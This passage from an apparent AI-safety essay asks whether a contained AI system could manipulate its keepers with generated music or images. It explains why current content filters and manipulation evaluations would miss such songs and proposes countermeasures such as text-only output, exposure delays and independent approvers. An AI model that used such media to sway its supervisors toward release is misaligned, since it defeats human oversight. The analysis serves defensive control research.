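Listeners also seem capable of more pleasure than a familiar recording gives them. Levodopa made people enjoy the same music more in Ferreri's experiment, and Kondoh and colleagues cite another in which magnetic stimulation of the brain affected musical pleasure. But a drug acts on the brain directly, and it doesn't follow that any sound could have the same effect.

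Researchers have begun using brain scans to search for new sounds. *From Predefined Auditory Stimuli to Brain-Guided Generative Auditory Neuroscience* (Li and He, 2026) describes work by Xing and colleagues, who used brain responses to synthesise sounds for regions that prefer speech or music. The results sounded unlike natural speech or music, but the regions responded to them as intended, and so did listeners in behavioural tests. This is good evidence that effective sounds exist outside the range that people normally make, though it doesn't show that they have a stronger effect than a good song.

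Gaziv's altered photographs activated cells in macaques' brains more strongly than ordinary ones did, but Chen's optimised pictures activated people's amygdalas no more than the best existing photographs did. The electrodes in the macaques' brains may explain the difference.

The number of possible songs is also a weaker argument than it seems. If the effects of songs follow a bell curve, the best of a million random songs is about 4.8 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million million is about 7, only about one and a half times as far. A clever search can do better than random sampling, and a few songs might have effects far larger than a bell curve would predict. Nobody has measured enough songs to know the shape of the distribution, which is partly why people disagree about undiscovered music.

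Habituation is another reason for doubt, because a stimulus loses its effect as people get used to it. In Kondoh and colleagues' experiment, the pleasure detected by the sensor fell from song to song across the playlists, though tiredness could also have caused this. Jin mentions that an AI system could avoid wearing out one song by never repeating itself. But Jin also notes that, on one theory, musical pleasure depends on expecting one thing and sometimes getting another, so music that matched the listener perfectly would lack the surprises that make it enjoyable.

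Listeners also respond differently to the same song. In the chills experiment, every song was somebody's proven favourite, but most had far less effect on the listener they were paired with. A single song that overwhelmed everybody would have to rely on responses that nearly all listeners share, such as the startle reflex, and those are crude. A system could instead make a different song for each keeper, but it would need personal information, which containment makes scarce.

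The body's response has limits too, and rhythmic music barely raised listeners' heart rates. Engineers have tried adding pulsing tones to calm music to increase its effect on the brain. Mallik and Russo (2022), in *The effects of music & auditory beat stimulation on anxiety*, tested the combination in a trial with 163 people who took medication for anxiety. Researchers disagree about how well the tones work, which suggests that their effect is much weaker than a sedative's. Mullen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the dose-response relationship between music and anxiety reduction*, cite earlier research as suggesting that music with the tones relieves anxiety better than music alone, while Jin cites a large trial in which the tones added no benefit.

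None of these limits rules out much stronger music, because researchers have observed them only with music that already exists. To test the idea more directly, researchers could take the most effective songs from a very large catalogue, have an AI system compose rivals, and play both to new listeners who didn't know which were which. If the AI songs had a much stronger effect, and still did after a month of daily listening, that would support the view that people have missed something important. It would be more worrying still if the gap kept growing as the system spent longer searching, or if the songs changed what people did as well as how they felt.

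If the AI songs only matched the best of the catalogue, as the optimised amygdala pictures did, or if their gains showed up on a brain sensor but not in what listeners reported, then human composers have probably already found most of what there is to find. Music services are well placed to notice first if AI songs do better, since they have enough listeners to run the tests and would profit from a song that people found hard to turn off.

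## What filters check, and what else could narrow the channel

Companies that offer music and image generators check both users' requests and the generators' output. The checks mostly look for content forbidden in advance, such as a threatening lyric or a copy of a famous song. A tune with harmless lyrics that made listeners careless would almost certainly pass.

### What developers check today

When a user names an artist in a song request, Google's Gemini app is supposed to treat that artist's style as loose inspiration, according to The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Lyria 3*. Filters then compare the finished track with existing content. Every track also gets a SynthID watermark, Google's hidden mark for AI-made files.

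The music model produces its lyrics as text, which a text filter can read. *Lyria 3* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for the model, lists other precautions. The developers filtered the training data, had specialists try to make the model break its safety policies, and added safety filters to the finished product.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for developers who use Google's models, describes several more safeguards. Developers can choose how strictly to filter common types of harmful content, stop sensitive data from leaking, and use Gemini to check cases that simpler filters might miss. Images from the Gemini 3 Pro Image model carry signed metadata in the C2PA format, so people can verify that AI made them.

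Marks of origin do little to protect keepers, who already know that the contained system made the song. A copyright filter might help by accident, because it stops the system from reproducing a keeper's favourite song, which would probably affect that keeper far more than an unfamiliar one. A content filter for pictures may also limit their emotional effect, because some of the most upsetting photographs show injuries and other things that such filters look for. Music has no real equivalent, because a filter would have to block ordinary elements such as chords.

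None of these checks measures how a song or picture affects anyone's mood or behaviour. Google DeepMind did test Lyria 3 on moods, but only on how well its music could represent them. A model that does well on this test is good at writing sad songs, a skill that customers want and that a manipulative system would also need.

The developers also list reinforcement learning from human feedback among their precautions. In this training, people judge a model's outputs and the model learns to make more of what they prefer. If the judges preferred songs that moved them, the training was itself a feedback loop between the model and an audience.

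Using Gemini as a filter is probably the closest thing to a check on emotional effects, because a developer could ask it whether a picture seems designed to frighten people. But it would have to predict the effect from the picture's content, which Gebhardt's network did badly.

### How laboratories test models for manipulation

Laboratories also test whether their models can manipulate people, usually before release. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 definition, a model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so could be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 of the framework still covers harmful manipulation.

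Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of one model against this threshold. The company recruited 610 people in Britain. Some chatted with a model that was told to persuade them of a particular view and was allowed to manipulate them. The others read cards with common arguments on the same topic. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's opinions and actions more than the cards did on most measures, but no more than its predecessor. The results were far below the level at which the company would have raised an alarm.

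Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, expanded this into nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Then they could act on their views, for example by giving up part of their bonus to a campaign group or staking it on the investment they had picked. (The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told everyone so afterwards.)

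As before, some people read cards and others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro. In one condition, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden aim using manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, the model had a hidden aim but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone.

A separate AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without them. Yet the two were about equally effective at changing people's views on policy and getting them to sign petitions. The instructions did help in some cases, such as strengthening people's preference for an investment.

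Appeals to fear and guilt went with less change in people's views, perhaps because people noticed and resented them, while attacks on other groups went with more. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct for how many they calculated, so a few could be flukes. Still, counting manipulative phrases seems to be a poor guide to whether manipulation works, even in text, where an inspector can read every word. For music, nobody has an equivalent of the list of eight techniques to count.

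Akbulut and colleagues tested only text. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind would next study audio, video and image inputs. If "inputs" means what users show to a model, that research could leave out the songs and pictures a model makes.

Later assessments in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also cover harmful manipulation, so this kind of test is becoming routine.

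Two sets of tests could still both miss a contained system that used music to manipulate its supervisors. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold for Gemini 3 Pro covered misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. The company separately tested how well the model could act stealthily and understand its situation, to assess whether it might pursue goals of its own. A laboratory could run both sets of tests without checking whether a model would manipulate its own supervisors.

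In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models agree to persuade people of terrible things. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Refusals are useful when the request is recognisably bad, but a model has no reason to refuse a keeper who asks for calm music to play in the office.

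Testing music in the same way wouldn't be very hard. King says Google DeepMind is publishing all the materials needed to repeat its studies, so researchers could keep the petitions and bonuses, replace the chat with a song, and replace the cards with silence. But they might need more people. Dividing 10,101 participants evenly among three subjects and three conditions gives groups of about 1,100. With groups of that size, researchers could reliably detect a gap of about six percentage points, according to the earlier formula for comparing two songs, but a song's effect on behaviour could easily be smaller.

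### Why emotional effects are hard to filter

A lyric filter can work because some words are unacceptable in almost any song. Emotional effect can't be filtered the same way, because music is meant to move people. The same slow piano piece can accompany a funeral, a charity appeal or a keeper's decision about network access. If it's manipulative in the last case, that's because of the system's goal and the timing, neither of which is in the file. A filter could reject every track that strongly affects mood, but it would reject the best music first and leave keepers with little reason to have music at all.

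As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A filter has to decide before anyone has listened, so it can't use evidence of actual harm as a court can.

Software would also need examples to learn to recognise manipulative songs, and nobody has a collection of songs known to have made people break rules. Researchers could build one by testing songs on people, but that might take more than a thousand listeners per song. Listeners' reported moods are much easier to collect, but software trained on them would learn to find moving songs, which are very common, rather than manipulative ones.

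Suppose that somebody solves all this and builds a detector that catches 90% of manipulative tracks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. A music service runs it on 10 million tracks, of which 1 in 100,000 is manipulative. That makes 100 manipulative tracks, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 99,999. The share of flagged tracks that are really manipulative is

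90 / (90 + 99,999) ≈ 1 / 1,112

or about 1 in 1,100. At three minutes a track, listening to everything flagged would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, and the person doing it would have to hear the manipulative songs. For even half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 ordinary track in 111,000.

The detector is much more useful to keepers than to the music service. If a contained system is trying to manipulate its keepers, far more than 1 in 100,000 of its songs may be manipulative. If 1 in 10 were, about 10 of every 11 songs the same detector flagged would be manipulative. Keepers can also discard every flagged song without listening to it, because they would lose only 1 in 100 harmless songs. The music service would have to delete about 100,000 harmless tracks and deal with complaints from their composers.

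So the base rate is a strong argument against screening a whole catalogue this way, but only a weak one against screening a single suspect system. Keepers can't screen such a system this way because the detector doesn't exist, and even if it did, it would miss one manipulative song in ten.

### Measures that need no detector

Keepers can reduce the risk without working out which songs are manipulative. To manipulate them, a song has to carry something past the filter, change their mental state, and thereby change what they do in the way the system intended. Each of the following measures interferes with at least one of these steps.

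| Measure | What it prevents or weakens | What it leaves untouched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only text | Sounds and pictures getting past a text filter | Persuasion in writing | All music, photographs and diagrams |
| Have people perform a score | Recorded sound getting past the filter; the system's aim | Melody, key and harmony | Musicians and rehearsal time |
| Re-encode every file | Hidden data getting past the filter | Nearly everything people hear or see | A little quality |
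| Limit exposure | Moods affecting decisions; the system's aim | Lasting associations with a song | Waiting, and less music |
| Have several people decide | One person's mood settling the outcome | Anything that sways everyone alike | More staff, slower decisions |
| Keep listeners away from authority | A listener's mood leading straight to a dangerous act | What listeners tell the people in charge | More staff, less informed decisions |

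Most keepers probably don't need music, so allowing only text is the obvious choice for them. Pictures are harder to give up because engineers use diagrams and charts. For a chart, keepers could ask for the numbers and plot them with their own software, so that the system can't choose the colours or layout. Neither measure addresses typed argument, which has had larger effects on people than any song in these experiments. Giving up diagrams could even make that problem slightly worse if the system has to describe in several paragraphs what one diagram would have shown.

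A written score gives the system less control because the performers choose the instruments and how loudly to play. But the score keeps the features that worked best on strangers. Wu's computer renderings strongly changed students' moods without any expressive playing. Performers could change the speed and the key, but changing enough to be safe would more or less mean writing their own piece. They also play the piece many times in rehearsal, so they shouldn't have access to the system.

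Re-encoding means opening a file and saving a new version with slightly less detail. It takes little enough computing to do every time. It should destroy fragile hidden data, but keepers can't count on it to remove everything, since robust watermarks can survive even when an image is printed and photographed. It can also strip out signed metadata about a picture's origin, so keepers should record that separately. A re-encoded song sounds almost the same as the original, so it will affect listeners in almost the same way.

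Of the six measures, limiting exposure probably gives the most protection for the effort. Feelings from music last up to about 40 minutes, so if people wait an hour after hearing the system's music before they approve a request or inspect an output, most of the direct effect should be gone. This means an hour's delay on the days when people listen. Playing the music less often also gives the system fewer reactions to learn from. The waiting rule wouldn't prevent learned associations, so keepers should also choose when the music plays.

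Requiring several people to approve a request can greatly reduce the risk, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose a request needs the approval of two keepers, each of whom gives in to 1 forbidden request in 1,000, and that their lapses are independent. Both would then give in to about one forbidden request in a million. If music raised each keeper's rate to 2.9 in 1,000, as it might at the ratio from Ziv's first experiment, both would give in to about 8 in a million, which is still less than a hundredth of the rate for a single keeper without music.

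Two people who share an office and a loudspeaker don't have independent lapses, however. Suppose that a song makes both keepers careless on the same 1 day in 100, that each then gives in to 1 request in 10, and that neither gives in on other days. Each keeper's overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, but both now give in together once in

1 / (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10,000

requests, 100 times as often as with independent lapses. So the second keeper should be somewhere else, or at least should not have heard the song. Each should also write down a decision before talking to the other, because people influence each other, as the players in Kniffin's game probably did. None of this helps against a misleading report that convinces both of them.

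Keepers could go further and let only people without authority over the system listen to its songs. These listeners would have no passwords and no power to approve anything, so they couldn't release the system even if they became careless or grew fond of it.

The listener could still speak in its favor. To limit that, the people in charge could accept only a rating from 1 to 5, which carries at most 2.3 bits, and use it only to decide whether to keep the song. They would then be judging music they have never heard, which is odd for a music project but tolerable for a security test. A team of three may also be too small to spare someone as the listener.

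If the keepers release a song to the public, most listeners will have no authority over the system. This protects the containment but not the listeners, because if a million people hear the song, even a very weak effect can change what some of them do.
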